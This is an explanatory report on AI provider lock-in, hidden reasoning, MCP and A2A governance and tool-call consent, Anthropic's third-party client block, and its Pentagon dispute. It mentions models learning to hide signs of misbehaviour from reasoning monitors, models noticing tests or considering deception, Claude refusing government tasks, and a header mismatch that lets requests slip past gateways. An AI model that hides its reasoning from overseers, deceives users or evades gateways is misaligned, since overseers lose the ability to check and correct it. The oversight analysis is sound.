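Other differences are harder to notice, because the layer silently ignores most fields it doesn't support. It ignores "user", which can carry a code for each person, as OpenAI's safety identifier does. Anthropic's layer also always leaves the "refusal" field empty. OpenAI's format uses this field to show that the model has declined a request, so a program that counts refusals by checking it will count none, even when Claude declines requests. With some models, an unusual randomness setting can also mean that the text lacks Claude's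 watermark.

If the tool uses Responses, the firm could send Open Responses requests to Databricks, which translates them for Claude. Databricks doesn't support stored conversations, so OpenAI's identifier for the kitchen case doesn't work there and the firm has to send the whole transcript. Databricks accepts the safety identifier and returns it with the answer, but the identifier has no effect with models from other developers.

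| Part of the application | Does it move? | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Yes | Send the full transcript |
| Tool descriptions | Yes | Test that Claude fills in the parameters correctly |
| Hidden reasoning | No | Pass on a summary or the tool's own notes |
| Conversation stored by OpenAI | Not by its identifier | Rebuild it from messages and tool results |
| Memory kept by the provider | Only what the provider lets customers export | Keep important facts in its own database |
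| Moderation settings and access approvals | No | Configure filters and apply for access again |
| Abuse logs | No | Keep its own record of users it has blocked |

The last row has a drawback for safety. If OpenAI has warned the firm about one of its users, Anthropic doesn't learn of it from the transferred messages. Unless the firm blocks that user itself, the user starts with no record at Anthropic.

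Moving in the other direction would raise the same problem with reasoning. Anthropic attaches an encrypted copy of Claude's full reasoning to its replies, and customers have to return it unchanged. Google does something similar with Gemini. According to Google's *Thought Signatures*, a request to a Gemini 3 model fails if the customer's software leaves out the encrypted reasoning when it returns a tool's result. Customers who follow these rules still can't use the encrypted reasoning with another company's model.

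### How much the hidden state is worth

In July 2026, Mozilla AI, an offshoot of the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, argued in *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* that this hidden state is a new form of lock-in. The argument also covers compaction, in which the provider condenses a long conversation into an encrypted item that customers can't inspect or translate for another model. A customer can write out the conclusions in plain text, but the next model has to reconstruct the reasoning behind them.

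Mozilla AI's main evidence is a result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The figures come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026). OpenAI was puzzled by the official score of 7.8% for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the official harness, the program that connected the model to the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

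OpenAI ran the model on the public games with the official harness and then with its own, which kept the model's reasoning and used compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens (units of text). Players score higher when they need fewer moves relative to people, and OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI changed both settings at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning.

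ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, later ran its own test of a newer model on unpublished games. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, compares a standard harness, in which the model can carry forward notes in plain text, with one that uses the provider's hidden reasoning and compaction.

| Tester and model | Games | Without hidden state | With hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
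| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra, low effort | Semi-private | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The outside test makes the technical claim much more convincing. Even at maximum effort, a model with only its own notes did far worse than the same model with its hidden state. But neither test involved a change of provider. A customer that switches in the middle of a task loses the accumulated state once, and then the new provider starts building its own. In the kitchen case, that might mean repeating a few seconds of reasoning. The loss is more serious for an agent that has worked on something for days, or for an application that uses one company's model to plan and another's to write code, since the two can't share their reasoning. OpenAI's older models gained 3% and 5% on more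 ordinary work, which suggests that hidden state matters less for many customers than it does in puzzle games.

Mozilla AI also goes too far in describing the result as an example of closed, proprietary harnesses inflating scores, because OpenAI recommended the two settings to all its API customers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings like these as fair, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now labels the two kinds of result separately.

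Mozilla AI has an interest in the argument because it is building Otari, an open-source product for managing AI models and agents, which the article promotes at the end. Still, the article sensibly advises developers to treat a provider's hidden state as a temporary aid and keep the authoritative record themselves.

### Who should see the reasoning

Developers give several reasons for hiding reasoning. Coffey and Mital write that the reasoning can contain false statements and harmful content that would not appear in the final answer, and that revealing it would create "competitive risks" for OpenAI. A rival could learn from the reasoning or use it to train a copy. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* says summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse".

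OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Coffey and Mital quote, argues against having to publish a model's reasoning. OpenAI wants to read the reasoning for signs that the model is, for example, manipulating a user. For that to work, the model needs "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form", so OpenAI can't train it to reason politely or in line with company policy. But unpolished reasoning may be unfit to show customers. If OpenAI had to publish it, the company would be under pressure to clean it up, and a model trained to produce presentable reasoning might learn to leave out the signs of misbehavior.

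Critics reply that customers lose a way to check the model's work. In the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, McCanna found a 600-character signature in place of the reasoning. Anthropic holds the key, and McCanna reports that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full text. McCanna warns firms that promise their own clients an audit trail. They can show which commands an agent ran, but if the agent deletes the wrong files, they may have only a summary of its reasoning.

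Outside researchers have the same difficulty. ARC Prize notes that it can't see the reasoning state Astra used for its best scores. It could still score the games because it could see every move. But researchers need the reasoning far more if they want to know whether a model realised it was being tested or considered deceiving someone.

Pachocki's argument is a good reason to withhold raw reasoning from the general public, but not from an independent evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement. A few such evaluators would put little pressure on OpenAI to make the text presentable. The competitive reason also applies more weakly to them, since a contract can forbid them to train models on what they read. OpenAI also lets anyone who runs gpt-oss see that model's raw reasoning, so it accepts exposure in some cases, though the risks may be greater with its strongest models.

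When a customer doesn't allow OpenAI to retain data, OpenAI decrypts the encrypted reasoning that the customer sends back, uses it in memory and discards it. The customer may then have the only lasting copy, which only OpenAI can decrypt, so neither could read the record after an accident without the other's help. Open Responses lets each provider decide when to decrypt such records, but a contract or a regulator could settle in advance when OpenAI must do so.

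### The Interoperable Context letter

On 7 December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the workplace software company Notion addressed part of the complaint about lock-in. In a letter, *Interoperable Context* (2026), they promised more support for standards that let customers move information from one AI tool to another. PYMNTS reported the plan the same day in *Tech Giants Team Up to Make AI Data Portable* (2026). The signatories want customers to be able to reuse documents, instructions, plugins and "skills" (written procedures for an agent), so that a new coding agent could have a company's rules from the start. They set no deadline and invited other companies to join.

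The letter makes an exception for the things that are hardest to replace. The signatories think it fair for both customers and providers to want past conversations, stored memories, personal preferences and other "internal states" kept private within one service. They add that providers may need to protect information about their models. For the claims tool, the promise would cover the insurer's policy documents and the firm's instructions, which the firm probably already has, but not the hidden reasoning or anything OpenAI had stored in memory about the employees.

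Privacy is a weak reason for such a broad exception. Users who want to keep a conversation from strangers may still want to take it to another provider, and providers could ask for consent first, as Moure and colleagues proposed. The exception for model information is easier to defend, particularly where it covers raw reasoning.

### The service after others copy the format

When other providers copy a developer's request format, the developer loses the most control over firms with simple applications, which can switch by changing a few lines of code. Firms whose agents depend on months of stored state lose more by switching.

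The developer keeps almost all its control over its own servers and can add conditions after customers have built their software. Anthropic, for example, now rejects requests from some accounts if the customer has altered the instructions, tools or messages that came before a piece of encrypted reasoning. The customer can remove the reasoning to get the request accepted, but then Claude can't use it. A competitor's copy of the message format doesn't help customers avoid this check if they still want Claude's answers.

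Copying the format doesn't give a provider the original developer's safeguards, as the ignored safety identifier shows. OpenAI can't make another company act on that field, and the specification doesn't require a provider to screen requests for misuse. Someone whom OpenAI refuses may still get a useful answer from another company, depending on that company's rules and how good its model is.

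## Agent protocols: who controls a standard after it is given away

In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins that connected ChatGPT to services such as Expedia and Instacart. A company described its service in OpenAI's format, OpenAI reviewed the plugin, and users installed it from a store inside ChatGPT. Microsoft said it would accept the same format in its own assistants, but only OpenAI could decide which plugins ChatGPT offered and for how long. OpenAI soon replaced plugins with custom GPTs, user-made versions of ChatGPT that call services through "actions". It stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended the remaining ones on 9 April. Companies that wanted to stay in ChatGPT had to move to custom GPTs, while OpenAI kept its patent on the plugin method.

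This control had a safety advantage. A service could mark an action, such as a purchase, as consequential, and ChatGPT would then ask the user for confirmation each time before taking it. OpenAI could guarantee this because it wrote the client.

### From Anthropic's project to a foundation

Anthropic released MCP as open-source software in November 2024. It had started as a project for Anthropic's own teams, according to the company's product chief, Mike Krieger, quoted in the Linux Foundation (2025) announcement of MCP's later donation. Connecting ten assistants to a hundred services could take 1,000 separate connectors, but if they share a protocol, each of the 110 programs has to support it only once.

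Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP within months. OpenAI announced support in March 2025 and Google in April, and Microsoft added MCP to its Copilot Studio that spring. OpenAI later built ChatGPT's new system for outside apps on MCP, replacing the earlier role of plugins with a rival's protocol.

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that looks after Linux and many other open-source projects. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 97 million downloads a month of MCP's Python and TypeScript development kits, and more than 10,000 active public servers. By July 2026, the MCP project counted nearly half a billion downloads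 a month across its main kits. Automated systems often download the same kit again each time they build a program, so these figures indicate wide use but not the number of users.

### One tool call, step by step

An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The client is the application that the user sees, including its connector, which exchanges messages with the server.

Suppose the insurer's payment system runs as an MCP server with a tool called "pay_claim", and the employee asks the claims tool to settle the flooded-kitchen claim for $2,000. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, sets out the exchange:

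1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs, here a claim number and an amount. It may list only the tools that the caller's credentials permit, so a trainee's client might never see "pay_claim".
2. The model reads the list, picks "pay_claim" and fills in the inputs.
3. The client should show the employee those inputs and ask for approval. Nothing has yet reached the payment system.
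4. The client sends the call, with credentials if the server requires them. The server checks the inputs and whether this caller may make payments.
5. The server may pause and ask for more, such as confirmation of the amount. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached.
6. The server makes the payment and returns the result, which the client passes to the model. The client should also record the call.

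The specification uses MUST for absolute requirements and SHOULD for recommendations that developers may ignore if they have a good reason. The authorisation rules in the table come from Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), and the other rules come from *Tools*.

| Duty | Who has it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs | Server | MUST |
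| Distrust a tool's labels about its own behaviour unless the server is trusted | Client | MUST |
| Check which login service issued an authorisation, if the response names one | Client | MUST |
| Never reuse credentials with a different login service | Client | MUST |
| Keep "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations" | Application | SHOULD |
| "Prompt for user confirmation on sensitive operations" | Client | SHOULD |
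| Show the inputs to the user before sending them | Client | SHOULD |
| "Log tool usage for audit purposes" | Client | SHOULD |

The overview in Model Context Protocol's draft of the current version uses stricter wording, but not as a formal requirement. It states that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", with "must" in lower case, and the same page explains that such words have their formal meaning only in capitals.

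Some of the mandatory rules also apply less often than the table suggests. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* reports that many implementations skip authorisation because it is optional. Skipping it may be harmless for a server that reads files on its user's own laptop, but not for one that pays claims.

The July 2026 version also began to phase out a feature called Logging. The loss for safety is limited because the feature mainly carried diagnostic messages from the server to the client. The client's record of its tool calls would matter more after a mistaken payment, but keeping one was already only a recommendation. MCP doesn't give Anthropic a copy of that record, and if the claims tool runs on an OpenAI model, the whole exchange can take place without Anthropic's servers.

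### Why a protocol cannot make the client ask

MCP governs only messages, and the approval in step 3 happens inside the client before it sends one. If the claims tool skips that approval, the payment system receives the same message. The protocol could require a field stating that the user approved, but a careless or dishonest client could fill it in automatically. The overview therefore says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

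The server's question in step 5 helps only if the client puts it to the user. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this feature to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. A dishonest client could let the model answer "accept", and Supabase's server could not tell the difference.

A server can get better evidence by dealing with the user directly. The insurer's payment system could send the employee a link to its own web page, ask for a login there and release the money only after the employee confirms. An agent that can operate the employee's browser might still click the confirmation button, so a code sent to a separate phone would be safer. *Security best practices*, in the Model Context Protocol documentation, does require a consent step for one kind of server, which connects clients to accounts on other services. Such a server must not record consent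 until the user has approved the server's own consent screen. This protects the linking of an account, but not each action that follows.

An employer can also put a gateway, a program that inspects traffic, between its agents and outside servers. Since July 2026, MCP messages sent over the web have had to carry the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the rest of the message. The insurer could use the gateway to block "pay_claim" for every agent without a human supervisor. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Akamai has warned that a message whose header doesn't match its body could get past such controls, so the server has to check that they agree. A gateway can also inspect only the traffic that the employer sends through it.

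In all these cases, enforcement depends on someone who runs a server or a network. OpenAI could enforce rules for plugins because it ran ChatGPT. Anthropic can enforce rules in Claude's own applications, but not in the many other clients that use MCP.

### Who decides what

According to the Model Context Protocol project's account of the donation, the foundation's board decides on investments, budgets, member recruitment and new projects, while each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction. The top tier of membership is limited to eight companies, costs at least $350,000 and guarantees a board seat. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists that tier as no longer available. Amazon's David Nalley chairs the board, and Anthropic's representative is an intellectual property lawyer.

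The foundation also has a technical committee and seven working groups, on subjects such as security and identity. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, says the working groups make proposals to the board and the committee. Since neither body directs MCP, a working group that wanted a stricter consent rule would have to persuade MCP's maintainers.

The Model Context Protocol has three ranks of maintainers. Ordinary maintainers look after particular parts of the project, such as a development kit. Core Maintainers vote on changes to the specification. Above them, two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and appoint or remove Core Maintainers. Its *Contributor ladder* says that Lead Maintainers hold the role for life, and that if one leaves, the other chooses the successor.

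Both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. The other six members of the core group are Peter Alexander and Paul Carleton of Anthropic, Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft, Kurtis Van Gent of Google, Clare Liguori of Amazon and Nick Cooper of OpenAI. Anthropic therefore employs four of the eight, including the two with a veto.

These people hold their positions as individuals. Model Context Protocol's governance rules reserve no seats for companies, so Soria Parra would keep the veto even after leaving for Google.

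Anthropic no longer administers the MCP name. MCP is now legally part of LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company that sets MCP's trademark rules and normally holds its projects' trademarks. Contributors keep the copyright in what they write and license it to everyone under Apache 2.0, which includes a patent grant.

The official registry, a public catalogue of MCP servers, has several backers, including Anthropic, Microsoft, GitHub (which Microsoft owns) and PulseMCP, a small company that led the early work. People from PulseMCP, GitHub and Anthropic were maintaining it at its launch in September 2025. The registry checks that publishers control the web domains they claim. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation policy* calls the registry "quite permissive" and says that it removes only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. Anthropic also runs a separate directory for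 Claude, which had just over 75 connectors at the time of the donation. Anthropic can be much more selective there, as can any other company with its own catalogue.

### How much control Anthropic kept

Anthropic gave up less in the donation than readers might assume. The software was already open, so competitors could use and modify it without permission. Soria Parra had written the governance rules in July 2025, five months before the donation, and Anthropic promised that they would "remain unchanged". In April 2026, with the foundation in place, Delimarsky, an Anthropic employee, became a Lead Maintainer, although the project could have brought in someone from another company.

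The amendment process also favours the Lead Maintainers, because only they can propose changes to the rules. Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve an amendment, so Anthropic's employees need at least two votes from other companies. But the Lead Maintainers can replace Core Maintainers, which weakens this check. LF Projects must also approve any amendment, which would make it harder for the Lead Maintainers to openly appoint Core Maintainers just to win a vote.

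*MCP Contributor Ladder* (Soria Parra and Novotny, 2026) gives preventing "organizational capture" as one reason for setting clear paths to promotion. The rules for working groups require anyone who settles a dispute to come from a different organisation than the parties, but no such rule applies to a Lead Maintainer's veto.

However, competitors have shaped much of MCP. Van Gent's group led the main change of July 2026, a redesign that lets any copy of a server answer any request. Amazon contributed an extension for long-running tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic built on OpenAI's earlier work to develop MCP Apps, which lets a server show forms and charts inside a conversation. Nalley says the move to the foundation made that partnership possible.

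OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could also abandon MCP if Anthropic used the veto to favour Claude. They could copy the specification, change it and support the new version in their own products. They would lose the MCP name and might split the existing supply of servers, but they have enough users to make the threat credible. Anthropic's employees therefore have more power to block a change than to impose one. For example, they could stop a proposal to delete the advice on human approval but could not make ChatGPT follow that advice.

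Anthropic can no longer end MCP the way OpenAI could end plugins. It can stop supporting MCP in Claude, but MCP servers would still work with other assistants.

### Agent2Agent and the newer protocols

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another instead of to tools. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and send that agent tasks. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August. In August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which by then had more than 250 members, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

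Google seems to have given up more control over A2A than Anthropic has over MCP. When IBM joined A2A's technical steering committee in 2025, the committee had representatives from eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that competitors will stay together only under governance "that no single participant controls". That argument fits A2A better than MCP, which competitors have adopted even though two Anthropic employees make the final decisions.

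A2A makes it harder to tell who has consented to what. Suppose the insurer's agent asks a repair company's agent to arrange a plumber, and the repair company's agent pays a deposit through an MCP tool. The insurer's employee may have approved the request for a plumber without seeing the deposit. The repair company's MCP client could ask someone for permission, but it would need a way to determine whose permission counted. Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, added signed agent cards. A signature can prove that the card came from the repair company, but not that the company's agent has permission to spend the insurer's money.

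Some users of A2A have dealt with this themselves. Tencent's WeChat lets phone assistants from Huawei and others start messages and calls through A2A, and requires what the foundation calls "dual authorization". Google and PayPal are developing a separate protocol to authorise payments between shopping agents and merchants.

Many other protocols appeared around the same time, though many of them do different jobs. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) quotes an analyst, David Mooter, who calls the situation a "land grab", and lists three protocols with the initials ACP alone. One connects coding agents to text editors, another, from OpenAI and Stripe, handles purchases, and the third is the IBM protocol that merged into A2A. Protocols compete more directly over how agents find one another. AGNTCY, which Cisco started, covers discovery and identity, and authors from Microsoft,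 Google and Hugging Face launched Agentic Resource Discovery in the summer of 2026.

Branscombe points out that whoever controls discovery can influence which services people find. A catalogue could use this control for safety by leaving out servers that accept payments without confirmation. But if there were several catalogues, such a server would need only one to list it. An agent can also bypass these protocols and call a service's API directly.

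### Whether agreement strengthens or weakens a safety rule

A shared standard can spread a safety rule quickly when every company gains from following it. The July 2026 version of MCP fixed a security flaw that could make a client confuse one login service with another. Clients must now check which service sent an authorisation before using it. A company that skips this check exposes its own customers, and many programmers will get the check by updating a development kit. If Anthropic had added the check only to Claude, it would not have protected users of ChatGPT and Gemini.

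Akamai's assessment of the same release is more mixed. It credits the new version with removing several old risks, including session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers, but argues that the redesign leaves developers to build important protections that the protocol used to provide. Akamai sells security products, so it has an interest in the warning. However, the project's own notes confirm that a server that needs to remember earlier calls must now manage that itself, and should check the caller's permission every time.

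Consent is a harder case because asking for approval annoys users and slows agents down. The Model Context Protocol specification has recommended human approval, as a SHOULD, since it first appeared in November 2024. Anthropic wrote that version before its competitors had any say, so the need for their agreement cannot explain why the rule began as a recommendation, though it could make the rule hard to strengthen.

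Model Context Protocol's *Design principles* suggests some objections to a stricter rule. The maintainers prefer features that still work when one side doesn't support them, and they are reluctant to add anything permanent to make up for current models' weaknesses. If the only reason for approval were that models make mistakes, the maintainers might expect better models to make it unnecessary. A supporter of the rule could answer that, however good the model is, the employee approves the $2,000 because the insurer gave the employee that authority.

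Agents that run unattended are another obstacle. In November 2026 the project described a draft extension for transferring files, in which the application asks the user before sending a file, or applies "agent policy" if no user is present. A compulsory human check would rule out many overnight tasks that customers want, so companies would probably agree more readily on a rule that lets them set such policies in advance.

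Agreement also takes time. MCP now has two regular releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. Apart from emergency fixes, new rules must be final about two and a half months before a release. A consent proposal that missed the January deadline would have to wait until September.

A common rule would still be worth having, since impatient customers couldn't escape it by switching clients. The protocol can't establish such a rule alone, but the owner of its name could help. The foundation that runs Kubernetes, widely used software for managing servers, lets companies use the name in their own products' names only if those products pass its compatibility tests. The Agentic AI Foundation could similarly connect each client to a dummy server, have the model call a harmless tool labelled as a payment, and check whether the client asks for approval. Companies that sell to insurers and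 banks would probably want to pass. The test wouldn't stop someone who writes a client to commit fraud, since they wouldn't need the name.

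## Two disputes over a developer's conditions: outside software and the Pentagon

A developer can decide which clients its servers will answer, even though a protocol can't make a client ask its user for approval. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped OpenCode, OpenClaw and similar programs from using Claude through their users' subscriptions. A few weeks later the Pentagon, a customer, demanded Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

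### Subscriptions and API keys

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that works with models from several companies, and it competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. A program like this can access Claude in two ways.

| | Subscription | API key |
|---|---|---|
| How the program gets access | The user signs in to a Claude account, and Anthropic gives the program a credential | The customer creates a key and enters it in the program |
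| Price | A flat monthly fee, with usage limits | A charge for each unit of text |
| Software Anthropic allows | Claude Code and Anthropic's other applications | Other companies' programs too |

OpenCode used to give its users the API's freedom at the subscription's price. Users signed in with their Claude accounts, and OpenCode copied a label that Claude Code attaches to its requests. Anthropic's servers therefore processed OpenCode's requests as Claude Code requests, and the flat fee covered them.

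Anthropic's current terms forbid outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own products, storing users' credentials or sending requests through a user's personal plan. Developers may run Claude Code for their users if they leave the program unmodified and each user signs in and pays separately. Anthropic says it may enforce these rules without notice.

### From the January block to the May credits

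*Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a blog post by a programmer who uses Claude Code daily and keeps OpenCode as a backup, gives the fullest timeline. The block began without announcement at about 02:20 UTC on 9 January. Subscribers who used OpenCode, OpenClaw, Cline or RooCode got an error message that their credential worked only with Claude Code. People with API keys were unaffected.

Anthropic had been enforcing the rule for about six weeks before publishing it. Between 17 and 20 February, it revised its consumer terms to limit subscription credentials to Claude Code and the Claude website. On 19 March, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, removed the Claude login and the copied label in a change titled "anthropic legal requests". On GitHub, 540 people gave the change a thumbs-down and 18 a thumbs-up. It is uncertain whether a court would have enforced Anthropic's terms, but Raad complied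 without a court ruling.

On 4 April Anthropic announced that subscriptions no longer covered outside tools, and offered a one-time credit of $100 or $200, depending on the plan. On 13 May it partly reversed the change, saying that from 15 June subscribers would get a monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200 to spend on Claude outside Claude Code, at API prices. Unused credit would not roll over.

Suppose a subscriber on the $200 plan uses OpenCode for work that would cost $1,000 a month at API prices. Before January, the subscriber paid $200. With an API key and no subscription, the work costs $1,000. With the May credit, the total is also $1,000, because the subscriber pays $200 for the plan, which includes $200 of credit, and $800 for the remaining work. The plan also includes Claude Code, but it no longer gives a discount on outside tools. One developer, Theo Browne, estimated that the change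 multiplied the price of such use by 25, which implies that the heaviest users had been getting about $5,000 of work for $200.

In its current terms, Anthropic still tells outside developers to use API keys, and its ban on routing requests through personal plans now also covers the Ultra plan. It isn't clear how a tool like OpenClaw can draw on a subscriber's credit without breaking that ban.

### Reliability, load and price

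Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, attributed the January block mainly to reliability problems. According to VentureBeat, he said that outside clients caused bugs and unusual traffic that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, and that users then blamed Claude for the failures. Claude Code sends Anthropic telemetry (data on how the program is running) that helps engineers trace faults. Anthropic's abuse filters also banned some subscribers automatically during the block, and the company said it was reversing those bans.

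These are reasonable objections to a program that is disguised as another. If OpenCode's requests look like Claude Code's, an engineer can't easily tell which client caused an error. The same confusion could weaken safety filters. A filter tuned to Claude Code's normal traffic may flag an honest OpenCode user, and if engineers loosen it to avoid false alarms, it may miss a dishonest one.

However, they don't explain why the restriction depended on how users paid. Anthropic blocked outside tools on subscriptions but never on API keys, even though an OpenCode user with an API key presumably sends it no more telemetry than one with a subscription. In May, Anthropic let outside tools back onto paid plans once it could charge for each use.

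Load is a better explanation, though it is hard to separate from price. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that a person may send a few hundred prompts a day while an agent can generate thousands of requests, and that Anthropic had been struggling to find enough computing capacity. In late 2025, a technique nicknamed "Ralph Wiggum" became popular. It keeps Claude working in a loop until its code passes the tests. With a flat fee, a subscriber could leave such a loop running overnight at no extra cost. Claude Code could run these loops too, but Anthropic set the limits on how fast they ran there.

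Users estimate the subsidy at $1,000 to $5,800 of API use a month on the $200 plan. Those figures are based on list prices, and Anthropic's own costs are probably lower. The $1,000 estimate is for heavy use of Claude Code itself, so outside tools were not the only source of the problem.

Anthropic also had a competitive interest, since every subscriber who gave up OpenCode was a possible user of Claude Code. In the same week, staff at Elon Musk's AI company xAI lost access to Claude in Cursor, a code editor. An xAI co-founder told colleagues that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was now enforcing this policy against all its major competitors. In August 2025 Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access. OpenAI had reportedly been using Claude to benchmark its own models and test safety responses. Anthropic considered that a breach of its ban on competing uses, which shows that a clause protecting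 a business can also hinder safety testing.

None of the reasons Anthropic's staff gave concerned the permission step. A programmer with an API key could still connect Claude to a client that runs every command without asking. To guarantee human approval, Anthropic would have had to restrict API customers too, and they pay full price.

### OpenAI's offer to OpenCode users

OpenAI quickly tried to win over the people Anthropic had blocked. Within days, Raad announced that OpenCode would work with OpenAI to let subscribers to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use their plans inside OpenCode. By February, OpenAI had similar arrangements with OpenHands and RooCode. When Anthropic announced its credits in May, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

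Google did the opposite. In mid-February it restricted the accounts of Gemini subscribers who had connected through OpenClaw, also without warning. Two of the three companies decided they couldn't or wouldn't support outside agents at a flat price, which makes load a more believable motive. OpenAI may have had spare capacity, or may have thought the new customers were worth the loss.

OpenCode users could switch easily because the program, its settings and their habits stayed the same, and only the model changed. In terms of the earlier inequality, s was close to zero, so Anthropic had to rely mostly on q, its lead in quality. The blogger still considered Claude the best model for agents and so kept using Claude Code, but now advises every team to have a second provider ready.

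Nobody has published how many subscribers left. Angry posts and thumbs-down votes come from the people who care most, so they are a poor guide to how other subscribers reacted. If Anthropic was short of computing capacity, it may have gained from losing customers who used far more than they paid for.

### The Pentagon's demand

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The most detailed history of the dispute that followed is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov, which had a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. The policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

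For about two years these bans caused no recorded trouble. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that it took on Google, OpenAI and xAI at the same time. The Pentagon therefore had other suppliers before the dispute began.

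In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two bans, which concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law was not enough. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

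On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

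The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label a little over an hour later and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Michael was the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon and written the memo supporting the label.

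### What Anthropic could still control

Anthropic couldn't refuse requests to Claude Gov the way it can on its own servers. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. A safeguard inside Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but the safeguard couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. Lin called the two bans "a purely contractual limit". If the Pentagon had ignored them, Anthropic might never have found out.

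Anthropic's only technical influence was through training. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The incident the government cited most in Lin's court involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it for use, though testers can't try every situation in which a model might refuse.

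Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic presented evidence that it had no way to do so, the government stopped pressing that point and argued instead that Anthropic could "poison" a future version. Michael also said that Anthropic had wanted "an approval role" in military operations. He based this on a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic said the Pentagon could call in real time to request an exception to a ban. Anthropic presumably meant to offer flexibility, but the Pentagon saw having to call for an exception as giving Anthropic a veto.

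The other incident concerned the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had apparently asked a contractor about Claude's use in it. Michael took this as a sign that the company might withdraw its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

### Two statutes, two results

Hegseth had applied the supply-chain label under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two different courts. The law firm Jones Walker explains that one statute is specific to the Pentagon, while the other applies across federal procurement and sends certain challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

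| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
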